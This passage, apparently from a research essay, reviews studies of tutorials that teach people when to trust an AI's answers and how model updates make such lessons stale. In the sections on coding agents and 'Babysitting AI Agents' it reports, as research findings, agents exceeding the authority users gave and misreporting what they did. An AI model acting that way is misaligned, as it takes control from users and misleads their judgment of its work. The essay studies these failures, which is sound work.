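A warning gave the AI's accuracy on that type of case or said how often it confused the two classes. Everyone with the AI also read that it was 90% accurate, so the people without warnings are a control group who saw only that figure. But the AI was right on only 22 of the 30 cases, or 73%. The researchers chose this mix to keep the task short and argue that it doesn't affect the comparison, since both groups read the same false figure. It could still exaggerate the benefit of warnings, because people who saw only the inflated figure were probably more likely to follow the AI's mistakes than if they had seen an accurate one.

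Even with this possible advantage, the warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy over the AI alone in any task. People with warnings beat people with no AI by about 14 points on reviews and eight on birds. On satellite images, the groups did not differ, probably because people were already right about 90% of the time and had little to gain from a much weaker AI.

These tests could have missed a useful effect. If scores varied as much as in the driving study, 25 people per group would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about eight points, but not five. The lack of a significant difference between the AI with warnings and the AI without them therefore doesn't prove that warnings don't work.

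### Where warnings helped

The clearest result came from telling two woodpecker species apart. People with no AI did this fairly well. People with the AI but no warnings did significantly worse, because they trusted its wrong answers. People who had the AI and saw the warnings did as well as people with no AI.

There was no significant gain on the wrens or on either weak group in the other two tasks. On satellite images, people could spot the AI's errors without a warning. On hotel reviews, they were probably unable to use the warnings, because they still had to decide for themselves when the AI was likely wrong, and people without the AI were right only about 56% of the time.

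A review is either genuine or fake, so reversing an AI that is right 20% of the time gives the right answer 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on every review with a warning would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. People who saw the warnings scored below the AI's own 73%, so they would have done better by copying the AI every time.

When a task has two possible answers, a lesson could tell people to choose the opposite of the AI's answer if they are weak at the task and the AI is wrong often enough.

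### More reliance where there was no warning

Cabrera and colleagues expected warnings to help mainly on the cases that had them, but people who were given warnings also seemed to rely on the AI more for the other cases. They attribute this to the AI looking more dependable when its mistakes belong to a few known groups. Without warnings, its errors may seem to come from anywhere.

People can also take a missing warning as a sign that the AI is right. In this experiment, that was a sound inference. Seven of the AI's eight errors came with a warning, so it was right on 95% of the cases without one. But if an AI has important weaknesses that its developers haven't found, the same inference could lead people to accept the errors those weaknesses cause.

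The increase in reliance is less certain than the explanation implies. On ordinary cases, both groups with the AI did better than people without it in all three tasks, but the two AI groups didn't differ significantly. Based on the midpoints of the reported ranges for reviews, people did about 14 points better with the AI alone than without it, and about 21 points better with the AI and warnings, a gap of about seven points. For satellite images, the gap was only about one point. People with warnings also didn't rate the AI as more helpful or trustworthy.

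People in this study didn't have to recognise the weak groups themselves, so the result doesn't rule out the concern that a lesson about one weakness lowers trust everywhere. After a tutorial, someone who isn't sure where a region ends might stop using the AI for all similar cases.

People still needed practice to use the warnings well. In the reviews task, the accuracy of people with warnings rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each case, or 18 points over the session. In the bird task, it rose by about nine points. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, even people who see warnings could benefit from a few practice cases before starting work.

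### Onboarding that changes trust

Some studies compare ways of introducing an AI but measure what people think of it, not whether they use it well. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) presents three ways to set expectations for an AI that detects meeting requests in emails: stating its expected accuracy, using examples to explain how it detects a request, and giving users some control over its decisions. The examples don't teach people where the AI fails.

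Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied trust in an AI that assesses photographs of skin lesions. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) They recruited 418 adults in the UK and randomly gave each person one of five introductions to the AI. All five included the AI's overall accuracy in simple terms. One had no examples, while the others added examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fullest introduction had both and also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

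Each person then looked at 15 lesions. For each one, they saw a melanoma risk score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. They rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. Those who best estimated the AI's accuracy could win a bonus. The researchers combined the ratings of trust and trustworthiness because people gave nearly the same answer to both.

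| Introduction | Average trust, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, no examples | 67 |
| With confident predictions | 70 |
| With unconfident predictions | 71 |
| With one of each | 71 |
| With one of each and the AI's limitations | 73 |

Showing people examples did not significantly change their trust compared with showing them only the AI's overall accuracy. Learning about the AI's limitations raised both people's trust and their estimates of its accuracy by about six points, though one might have expected it to lower trust. Both increases remained significant after the researchers adjusted for people's general trust in AI and their knowledge of the subject. A separate questionnaire about the system as a whole showed no reliable difference after the same adjustment.

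Ventura and colleagues attribute the effect to the disclosure of limitations. But the introduction that disclosed the limitations also included both kinds of example, so the right comparison is the group that saw only those examples. The two groups differed by only about two points, which was not significant. Trust rose a little with each fuller introduction, so perhaps people trusted the AI more when they had read more about it.

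The higher trust also doesn't mean that people had become better judges of the AI. In all five groups, average trust was statistically indistinguishable from the AI's accuracy on the cases people had seen. But someone could match that accuracy on average by giving every prediction the same rating, so the match doesn't show whether people trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones.

The researchers also divided the cases into five sets, on which the AI performed differently. They measured *calibration*, the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's actual performance, and found that the set people saw mattered more than their introduction. The set explained about 31% of the variation in calibration for trust, and the introduction added about 3%.

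Much of that 31% could come from how calibration was measured. Suppose everyone gave the AI a rating of 70 on every set. They would be perfectly calibrated on a set where it was right 70% of the time, and 20 points off on a set where it was right 50% of the time. The set would explain all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed any difference. For the trust ratings themselves, the set explained only 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%, so there is much less reason to think that experience matters more than onboarding.

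People also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They were never told the correct diagnoses, so, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

The result is therefore weak evidence against tutorials about error regions. The examples showed confident and unconfident predictions, not a group of lesions on which the AI often fails. Participants got no practice with feedback and no rule to apply. They only gave ratings, so the study can't show whether any of the introductions would have led to better decisions.

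### Crowdworkers and experts

None of these experiments tested clinicians or other professionals on work they do for a living. Mozannar and colleagues designed their 2021 method for experts but tested it on crowdworkers. Ventura and colleagues chose members of the public because lay people increasingly use medical apps. A lay person who learns that the AI is unreliable for some lesions can see a doctor but can't diagnose those lesions without one.

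Experts could gain much more from the same lesson. In the earlier traffic-light example, the possible gain would rise from 8.75 to 13.75 points if the person were right on 90% of night scenes on wet roads instead of 70%. But experts may already know when to doubt the AI. Cabrera and colleagues point out that experts might notice its failures more often and be less influenced by descriptions of them. A trial with professionals should therefore first record when they defer to the AI without a lesson.

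## Results with language models

In a 2023 paper, Mozannar and colleagues found that the same kind of tutorial helped people judge road images but made no difference when the AI was a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answering exam questions. Two years later, Stringham and colleagues taught people the same rules about the same model and reported a large improvement. But they measured how well people predicted the model's failures, not how accurately people answered with its help, and much of the gain may have come from questions that no rule covered.

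### Seven lessons on exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues used 14 of MMLU's 57 subjects. The model did much better than its average on five, much worse on five and about average on four, so there were differences to teach. People saw a question with four options, the model's answer and its one-sentence explanation. Everyone who worked with the AI read the human-AI card first, and some then took seven lessons. Each test had 15 questions.

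| Help | Accuracy | Use of the "Use AI" button | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52.8% | – | 30.6 |
| AI and card | 75.0% | 40.0% | 23.6 |
| AI, card and tutorial | 74.4% | 40.6% | 21.0 |
| AI, card and recommendations | 69.8% | 34.2% | 29.5 |
| AI, card, tutorial and recommendations | 73.7% | 34.5% | 22.9 |
| AI alone | 72.9% | – | – |

The tutorial group scored 0.6 points lower than the card group, with a margin of error of nearly five points. The tutorial could have lowered scores by about five points or raised them by about four, though a gain as large as the one on road images is unlikely.

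The card listed the AI's accuracy as 69% and people's as 50%. Anyone who relied only on those two numbers would have deferred to the AI on every question and scored 72.9%. Neither the card group nor the tutorial group scored significantly higher.

### Recommendations without lessons

Among people who had the AI, those who saw recommendations beside each question but took no lessons scored lowest. This result led MIT News to report, in *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*, that telling users when to trust the AI, without training, led to worse performance. That summary of the study is misleading because it doesn't limit the finding to one task.

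The lower score occurred only on the exam questions. On road images, people with recommendations alone scored about four points above the card group. Neither difference was significant after correction (adjusted p = 0.101 for the exam questions), so the study doesn't establish that recommendations alone help or harm. People with recommendations alone also took about six seconds longer per question and one second longer per image, though the difference on images could easily be chance.

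Mozannar told MIT News that recommendations seem to confuse people, who also dislike being told what to do. This may be right, but the study didn't test it. People with recommendations alone ignored the AI more often, but that can't explain much of their lower score. They pressed the button on about six fewer questions in every hundred, and the AI was about 20 points more accurate than they were, so this would account for little more than one of the five points.

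In the news summary, "telling" meant giving advice on individual cases. Both groups in the comparison had already read the AI's accuracy on the card, so the result doesn't show that stating an AI's accuracy makes people perform worse, though the summary could also give that impression.

### Predicting where the model fails

Stringham and colleagues suspected that people had learned something that didn't show up in team accuracy. They reused the earlier study's questions and region descriptions, and added five questions that none of the taught rules covered. Participants said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, took the lessons, and then went through the same questions again.

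The researchers first tried this on six crowdworkers. Some gave nonsensical reasons for their choices, and others assumed they could consult other sources. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six people to have understood the task. They then recruited 20 people through their own network, all doctoral students in natural language processing or friends of those students.

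Eighteen of the 20 participants scored higher after the lessons. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009) and large compared with the spread of scores (Cohen's d = 0.88). Scores rose by an average of 20 points for people without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 points for the rest.

This is weak evidence that the lessons would help ordinary users. The sample was small, many participants already knew a lot about language models, and some may have wanted the study to succeed. The study also had no control group, although participants saw the same questions twice.

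The five extra questions may also account for most of the gain. The average score on them rose from 0% to 63%, at least partly because people had learned when to answer "uncertain". If these questions made up a quarter of the test, that rise would add about 16 points to the overall score. The other 15 questions would then have changed the overall score by between −5 and +4 points.

Results on those other questions varied widely by subject. Scores rose in nine subjects, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The table shows some of the largest changes, along with the AI's accuracy as listed on the card in the 2023 study.

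| Subject | Score before | Score after | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% | 42% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% | 86% (with psychology) |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% | 60% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% | 59% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% | 43% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% | 44% |

Eight of the nine subjects that improved appeared by name in the descriptions. None of the four subjects that got worse were named, and people seem to have matched some of them to the wrong rule. People were correctly taught that the AI does well on questions related to sociology, but they probably applied this rule to moral scenarios, one of its weakest subjects. Apparently as a result, the number of responses in which they expected the AI to fail on moral scenarios fell from 16 before the lessons to three afterwards.

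The drops in scores for machine learning and statistics are harder to interpret. People became less willing to use the AI for both subjects, probably because they applied a rule about its weakness in mathematics. Since their scores fell, the expected response must have been to use the AI. But the AI answered only 43% of machine learning questions correctly, so their caution may have been sensible.

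### Why the lessons didn't raise team accuracy

The model's errors fell into teachable groups, but people may not have been good enough at the questions to benefit. According to the card, people answered 50% of questions correctly overall, and the AI scored below 50% on only three of the listed subjects: global facts, machine learning and moral scenarios. If people also got half of these questions right and always answered them without the AI, they would score eight, seven and six points higher than the AI, respectively. Each subject supplied about a fourteenth of the questions, so the overall gain would be 1.5 points.

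People might also have beaten the AI at elementary mathematics. If they got 80% of those questions right, answering them without the AI would add another 1.4 points. Given the spread of scores in this study, reliably detecting the combined gain would take about 270 people per group, and detecting 1.5 points would take about 1,000. The study probably had 50 per group, as in the driving study.

People could have gained more by judging each answer separately. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they knew the right answer to about half of the questions it got wrong, or 14 of every 100 questions overall. A rule about a whole subject can't identify those questions.

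The lessons also had to improve on a card that already gave the AI's accuracy by subject. At least six of the 11 region descriptions overlap with a line on the card: marketing, psychology, sociology, global facts, mathematics and logical fallacies. The card group had therefore already read much of what the lessons taught. The driving card's categories were much harder to use, which may be one reason the driving lessons had more to add.

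Mozannar and colleagues attribute this result to the wide gap between people and the AI and to the AI's explanations, though in slides about the study they mention only the explanations. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes wrote that it couldn't answer without more information, for example because a question didn't specify which president it meant. Users who read such an explanation can doubt the answer without a lesson.

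This is plausible, but the researchers didn't report how often such explanations appeared or run the test without them. In a study described earlier, people who saw a language model's explanations rarely recovered from its wrong answers. Explanations that admit ignorance may work better than ones that defend an answer. Repeating the study with the explanations hidden from half of the participants could settle the question.

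Stringham and colleagues suggest that poor descriptions may have been at fault, since IntegrAI only partly recovered the known groups in their tests. But participants improved on several subjects with the same descriptions, so the descriptions can't be the whole explanation. The driving tutorial raised accuracy even though its descriptions were vaguer.

People misapplied some of the descriptions, but this should have lowered team accuracy only slightly. Someone who was right on half of the moral scenarios and wrongly began deferring to the AI on all of them would lose six percentage points on a fourteenth of the questions, or about 0.4 points overall. Better descriptions would have prevented that loss, but they couldn't have produced a large gain because people could beat the AI in so few subjects.

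The remaining possibility is that team accuracy was the wrong measure, as Stringham and colleagues argue. But if people learned the rules and still gave no better answers, the lessons hadn't helped them decide, and team accuracy was right to reflect that. The later study also didn't measure team accuracy, so it can't show that the same people learned the rules and failed to benefit.

The most likely explanation combines the first two: people had little to gain from answering alone, and they had already learned from the card most of what they could use. To test this, researchers could recruit people who are good at the AI's weak subjects and give half of them a card showing only the AI's overall accuracy. If the lessons still made no difference, the descriptions or the teaching would be more likely causes.

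### Studies from 2026

Nobody appears to have compared people who took a tutorial on where a current assistant fails with a control group that knew the assistant's accuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people handle wrong answers from AI. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

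In their review, Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling users where an AI tends to fail. They cite, among other evidence, the 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, which they describe as improving appropriate reliance across three domains. That description overstates the result, because the only clear gain on groups where the AI was weak was on two species of woodpecker. Blanchard and colleagues also found no study that compared error-prone content with safer content, so there is little evidence on whether people check an answer more carefully because of its subject.

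In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) came close to testing a tutorial without written rules. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written requests. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. People predicted each result before seeing it. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them 50 cents for each success.

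The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. It made no significant difference whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams. These averages combine all the new diagrams, so they don't show whether people bid less for the kind the tool had got wrong, which is what a tutorial is meant to teach. Anthis and colleagues suggest telling some participants about the error pattern in a future study.

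A broader lesson has produced a clearer improvement. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils at a French middle school a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils practised predicting whether a request would get a good answer, checking the answer, and revising the request. Two days later, they used a language model on six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested request, and half of the suggested requests left out important information.

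The 76 pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete requests, compared with 66.7% among the 40 pupils who did not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. They also judged the answers more accurately and got modestly better final scores.

The researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, and 27 pupils who had taken the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The workshop also didn't teach the weaknesses of a particular model. But incomplete requests are a useful error region, because users can recognise an incomplete request before sending it and complete it themselves. A user who learns that a model is weak at virology still has to be able to tell which questions are about virology, and needs another source for the answers.

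Teaching people only how an AI works may do harm. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions. Everyone watched a video on how to use the assistant, and half saw a version that also explained how it works. People who saw this version found the assistant easier to use, but tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions and left more grammatical errors in their letters.

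An earlier pilot with eight people had the opposite result. Mistakes appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who saw the fuller video and in 22% of those accepted by the rest. The reversal is a good reason to be careful with small studies, including the one with 20 participants.

### When users choose the task

In the exam study, the researchers chose the questions, and every answer was either right or wrong. People who use an assistant at work choose their own tasks, and its answers may be partly right. Besides accepting or ignoring an answer, they can edit it, ask a follow-up question or check one doubtful claim. A lesson about an assistant therefore has to cover what to check or change, as well as when to be careful.

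Overall accuracy is also less useful here because it depends on what each person asks. The card's 69% would be far too high for someone who used GPT-3.5-turbo only for machine learning, and far too low for someone who used it only for marketing. Coverage has the same problem, since a group that contains most of the AI errors one user encounters may contain none of those another user encounters.

Topics may not separate good answers from bad ones well either. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected people's reports on their own use of language models. The highest failure rates by topic were 31.6% for academic research and 29.0% for coursework. Even the higher rate gives an error ratio of 0.46, below the cutoff of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues used. These rates come from 38 and 62 conversations, so they could be off by more than ten points.

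Users often give no sign that anything has gone wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 conversations and found that users didn't visibly object in 79% of the failures. When they replaced the original replies with ones from three newer models, failures were far less common, but the great majority were still invisible in this sense. Some users may have noticed the problem and left. But those who didn't notice got no feedback, and Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback kept following an adviser that was always wrong. A designer who looks for error regions in users' complaints will also miss most of the failures.

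Coding agents have a similar problem. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models repeatedly on 50 software tasks, for 1,750 runs in all. Many failed runs ended with a plausible code change that didn't pass the tests, including 80% of Llama 4's failures and 68% of GPT-5's. Neither of these models is current. In one example, an agent misread the task in the same way on all five attempts, so running it again as a check would have falsely reassured a user.

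Consistent errors should be easier to teach than random ones if something about the task warns the user. Mehta found one such case, in which most of the models edited correct code when asked to fix a bug that had already been fixed. A lesson could show this and advise users to confirm that a bug still exists before asking an agent to fix it.

Agents can also do what a user asked in a way the user didn't want. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 kinds of such failure, drawn from Reddit posts about AI agents. They include exceeding the authority the user gave, misreporting what the agent did, and using up time and money without making progress. The list leaves out inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. A description of these failures has to cover how the agent behaves while it works, which the user can't tell from the request.

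The researchers then showed scenarios of these failures to 73 experienced users. The failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who hadn't. This might mean that seeing an example of a failure helps people catch it later, which would support using a tutorial. But people can only report failures they noticed, so the same pattern would appear even if they learned nothing from the experience.

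Tutorials for agents should include some lessons on when to interrupt the work. An agent may delete a file or send an email before the user has any answer to judge. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, stresses asking for confirmation before actions that can't be undone. It cites a finding by Virk and Liu that people who don't program often missed critical flaws in AI-written code analyses, even after an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes.

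A designer can avoid some of these difficulties by limiting the tutorial to one recurring job, such as summarising a company's contracts. The designer can then collect typical requests, have experts mark the faults in the AI's answers, and measure how often each kind of fault occurs. To test the tutorial, the designer can plant faults in some new summaries and count how many of those faults users find. The designer can leave other summaries unaltered to check whether users have also started to reject good work.

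## Keeping the tutorial true after the AI changes

An AI's error regions can change when it is updated, so a tutorial that was accurate when tested can become wrong. The new version may no longer have a weakness that users learned to work around, or it may fail in cases where they learned to defer to it. A tutorial can also go out of date while the AI stays the same, for example if people start using the traffic-light AI in a city where the lights look different.

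### What an update does to an old lesson

Suppose users have learned from the tutorial to answer alone in region B (night scenes on wet roads) and to defer to the AI everywhere else. An update then raises the AI's accuracy on B from 35% to 95%, the same as in region A. People are still right on 70% of B, so those who follow the tutorial are 25 percentage points less accurate there than if they deferred. Their team accuracy stays at 88.75%, while someone who skipped the tutorial and always deferred would reach 95%.

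Now suppose a different update fixes B but leaves the AI right on only 45% of scenes with low sun. These make up a fifth of all scenes and used to belong to region A. The AI's overall accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but team accuracy falls by ten points for users who follow the lesson perfectly.

| What the person does | Before the update | B fixed | B fixed, low sun now weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 80% | 95% | 85% |
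| Follows the old lesson perfectly | 88.75% | 88.75% | 78.75% |
| Spots 60% of B, wrongly flags 10% of A | 83.4% | 89.4% | 80.4% |
| Knows the current regions perfectly | 88.75% | 95% | 90% |

Users may not notice that the AI has improved on B, because people who answer those cases alone have little reason to look at its answers. They are more likely to notice the failures in low sun, but only if they find out the right answers.

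A lesson can become outdated even if the AI's accuracy doesn't change. *MUSCLE* (2024), a paper on language model updates, covers cases where the old and new versions are both wrong but give different answers. Users who have learned that a captioning system describes mountain climbing as skiing will correct its captions wrongly once it starts making a different mistake.

### Measuring compatibility

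Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed a measure of how well an update fits what users have already learned. If R₁ is the set of cases the old version gets right and R₂ the set the new version gets right, then

compatibility = |R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁|

A score of 100% means the new version makes no new errors. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter paper on the same work, gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate AI on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor accepts some of those mistakes.

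In the traffic-light example, the update that only fixes B scores 100%, assuming it breaks nothing else. The update that also creates the low-sun weakness scores 87.5% if the 40 extra errors in low sun are its only new ones. People who follow the old lessons will therefore do no worse than before if an update scores 100%, but the lessons may still be bad advice.

The researchers also define a local version of compatibility, which considers only the cases where a particular user trusts the AI. This version suits a tutorial better, because new AI errors do no harm in a region where users already answer without the AI.

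### A more accurate AI and a worse team

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates with their assembly-line game, in which workers either accept an AI's recommendation or press a button to get the right answer. Each worker judged 150 objects, and the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after the first 75.

For one group, the AI kept failing on the same kind of object. For a second, its new errors were a subset of the old ones, so an AI that had failed on blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. For a third, the new version failed on objects the old one had got right. The second group's compatible update improved team performance, but the third group's incompatible one left teams worse off than if they had kept the older, less accurate AI, because workers had to learn a new rule.

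The payments in the game help explain this. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, so someone who knew the rule perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update. If all of the new errors fell outside the old region, a worker who kept using the old rule would earn only 0.2 cents afterward. With the compatible update, the same worker would still earn 3.2 cents, just short of the new maximum of 3.4.

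The harm would be smaller in a job where a wrong answer has milder consequences. But workers in the game saw the result of every decision and could relearn the rule, which people in many jobs can't do.

### Training a compatible update

Bansal and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training sets improved every classifier, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%.

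The lowest score, for one of the classifiers that predicted hospital deaths, is surprising because it means that if the old version had been right on 70% of patients, the new one could be right on at most 58%. The researchers measured improvement by how well each version ranked cases by risk, which doesn't depend on the cut-off for predicting a death. So a change in how the predictions fell around that cut-off could have caused many of the new errors. Going from 200 to 5,000 examples is also probably a bigger change than most updates.

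Their remedy is to change what the training penalises. Ordinary training tries to reduce a loss L, which is higher when the classifier gives the right answer a lower probability. They add a second term:

L𝒸 = L + λD

D is the same loss, counted only on cases the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. If λ is 2, a mistake on one of those cases counts three times as much as a mistake on any other. At first, raising λ made the new version more compatible while lowering performance only a little, but high compatibility clearly lowered performance.

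The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's predictions, but this also pushes it to copy the old one's mistakes. All of these methods require control over the training, so a company that rents a language model can't use them.

### Updates to language models

Developers often update language models, and an update can make a model get questions wrong that it used to get right. Sheng and Lu examined six updates from about two years of releases in four families of small open models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026). In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

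The researchers mainly measured the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong, which is 100% minus Bansal's compatibility score. In five of the updates, the old version had solved 43 to 125 of the problems the researchers analysed from a set of 164 programming problems, and the new version failed on 10 to 17 of those solved problems. Compatibility was therefore at most 92% in all five updates. Larger models may be more consistent, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in the one model that had it.

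The new errors extended beyond the questions on which the old version had been least confident, especially on harder tasks. A designer therefore has to retest the new version on the whole set of cases, including those where the tutorial advises people to defer to the AI.

### What a rebuild costs

Running a new version on thousands of stored cases is usually cheap, but a new tutorial also needs data from people. In their driving study, Mozannar and colleagues collected the initial data from 25 people, then tested each kind of onboarding on 50 more. Collecting that initial data again and comparing a new tutorial with the card alone would take 125 people. At the study's rate of $3 for every 20 images, plus $2 bonuses, this would cost roughly $500 to $900.

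Recruiting 125 people for half an hour each is practical with crowdworkers, but with radiologists it would take more than 60 hours of specialists' time, and few hospitals employ that many. Reliably detecting a gain of three percentage points would take about 340 people in the test alone. If the developer released an update every three months, the designer would need well over a thousand people a year.

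Not all of the data has to be new:

| Data | Needed again after an update? |
|---|---|
| People's answers without the AI | Only if the cases or the users have changed |
| The AI's answers | Yes, but without new participants |
| People's prior reliance | Ideally, though the old lessons give a first estimate |
| Sorting of cases by each description | Yes, for new or reworded descriptions |
| Test of team accuracy | Yes, if the lessons have changed much |

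Between full studies, a smaller test of how well users predict the AI's failures can catch confusing lessons. Stringham and colleagues ran such a test for $390, with sessions of up to 75 minutes.

Users' time may be the largest cost. If 1,000 employees each spend ten minutes on new lessons, each update takes about 167 hours of their time.

### Changing only some of the lessons

To save time, the designer can rerun the search for regions and issue only the lessons that have changed. IntegrAI suits this because it looks for regions where advice would improve on what people already do. After an update, the designer can enter the old tutorial's advice as people's prior reliance, and the search will look for regions where that advice is now wrong. This assumes that people follow the old lessons, so the search may miss cases where they never learned them.

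Users also need to be told when an old lesson no longer applies. For the traffic-light AI, the designer could show night scenes on wet roads that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right, along with the new accuracy figure.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, found that this kind of comparison can help people recognise a bad update. In their study, 280 people corrected a simple game-playing agent and then judged whether an updated version was better. Some saw the two versions side by side on the board where their scores differed most, while others saw them on the board they had just used to correct the agent. When the update had made the agent worse across a range of boards, 72.7% of the first group chose the better version, compared with 42.0% of the second. The choice of board made little difference when the update had helped. The first group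 also saw only the most extreme difference, so a tutorial would need to add how often such differences occur.

The tutorial could also teach only regions where the AI has stayed weak through several versions. The best candidates are probably those where the AI lacks information that the user has, such as a patient's history, since better training can't supply it. But there may be few persistently weak regions, as the number of teachable groups differed widely between the models Stringham and colleagues examined. The AI may also improve in a region after the next update, even if it has been weak there through the last three.

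The designer could instead show the AI's current accuracy on similar cases beside each answer, so users don't have to relearn anything after an update. This works only if someone measures the new version's accuracy before its release and the regions still group its errors well. Because on-screen advice had poor results in the driving study, it is probably best to show these figures only for weaknesses that change often and to use lessons for the few that last.

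### Why not fix the errors?

Cabrera and colleagues see descriptions of an AI's failures as a useful stopgap while developers work on fixing them, and as a way to inform users about each update. They argue that developers often can't repair a single weakness in a neural network directly. They cite interviews in which practitioners fixed one problem and found that the model had started failing elsewhere, and another study in which practitioners limited updates for fear of this. The necessary training data, such as recordings of uncommon accents, may also be expensive or hard to find.

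In 2023, Cabrera and colleagues pointed to language models that still failed basic tests years after developers had learned of the problem, but many of the weaknesses taught then have since shrunk. The card in the 2023 exam study listed GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy as 69%. In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 85.2% on a harder version of the exam. Someone who still avoided AI for machine learning questions because of the old card would probably be less accurate.

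But better models still have weak regions, as GPT-5.4 did on the difficult reasoning tasks in the same study. Users can't put off using a model until every weakness is gone, and many have no say in what the developer fixes first.

Whether a lesson is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how much people use it before the next update. In the traffic-light example, a user with imperfect recognition is about 3.4 percentage points more accurate than one who always defers. Over three months (60 working days), that would prevent about 100 errors for someone who makes 50 decisions a day, but only about two for someone who makes five a week. The less frequent user might do better with a single sentence about the AI's main weakness.

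### Tutorials that mislead

A tutorial can also be false from the start. Mozannar and colleagues warn in a 2021 paper that someone could fabricate the AI's answers in the lessons to make workers rely on it in high-stakes settings. A manipulator could teach people almost any rule about when to defer to the AI this way.

A seller can make the tutorial misleading without fabricating anything, so the researchers are too optimistic in believing that their approach can give an unbiased overview if nobody manipulates the data. The AI in the traffic-light example is right on 35 of 100 scenes in region B, so its seller could easily fill a lesson with ten real successes. Ten scenes chosen at random from B would all be successes only about once in 36,000 tries. The seller could also hide B inside a broad region, such as "city streets", where the average accuracy looks good.

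Even honest designers select examples. The 2023 method uses only cases where the region's advice is right, so its examples illustrate the rule but aren't evidence for it. Users therefore also need the accuracy figures for the whole region. Even careful designers can leave out a serious weakness because, as Stringham and colleagues point out, the lessons won't cover a failure that is missing from the original data.

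An outside reviewer can't detect most of these problems by taking the tutorial. The reviewer should ask to see:

- which version of the AI the designer used for the lessons, which version people use now, and what has changed since
- all the cases from which the designer chose the examples, with the AI's recorded answers and the rule for choosing
- the accuracy of the AI and of people inside and outside each region, measured on new cases that people sorted using the description
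- the regions that the designer found but left out, and the reasons
- the results of a test against people who knew only the AI's overall accuracy, with separate figures for how often people deferred when the AI was right and when it was wrong
- the level of accuracy at which the designer will withdraw a lesson, and who checks it after each update.

The reviewer should also run the current AI on a fresh random sample from each region. Suppose a lesson advises people to defer because the AI is right 92% of the time. In a sample of 50 cases, the AI should be right on about 46. If its accuracy hadn't changed, it would get 40 or fewer right in less than one sample in 100, so the designer would have to explain such a result or withdraw the lesson.
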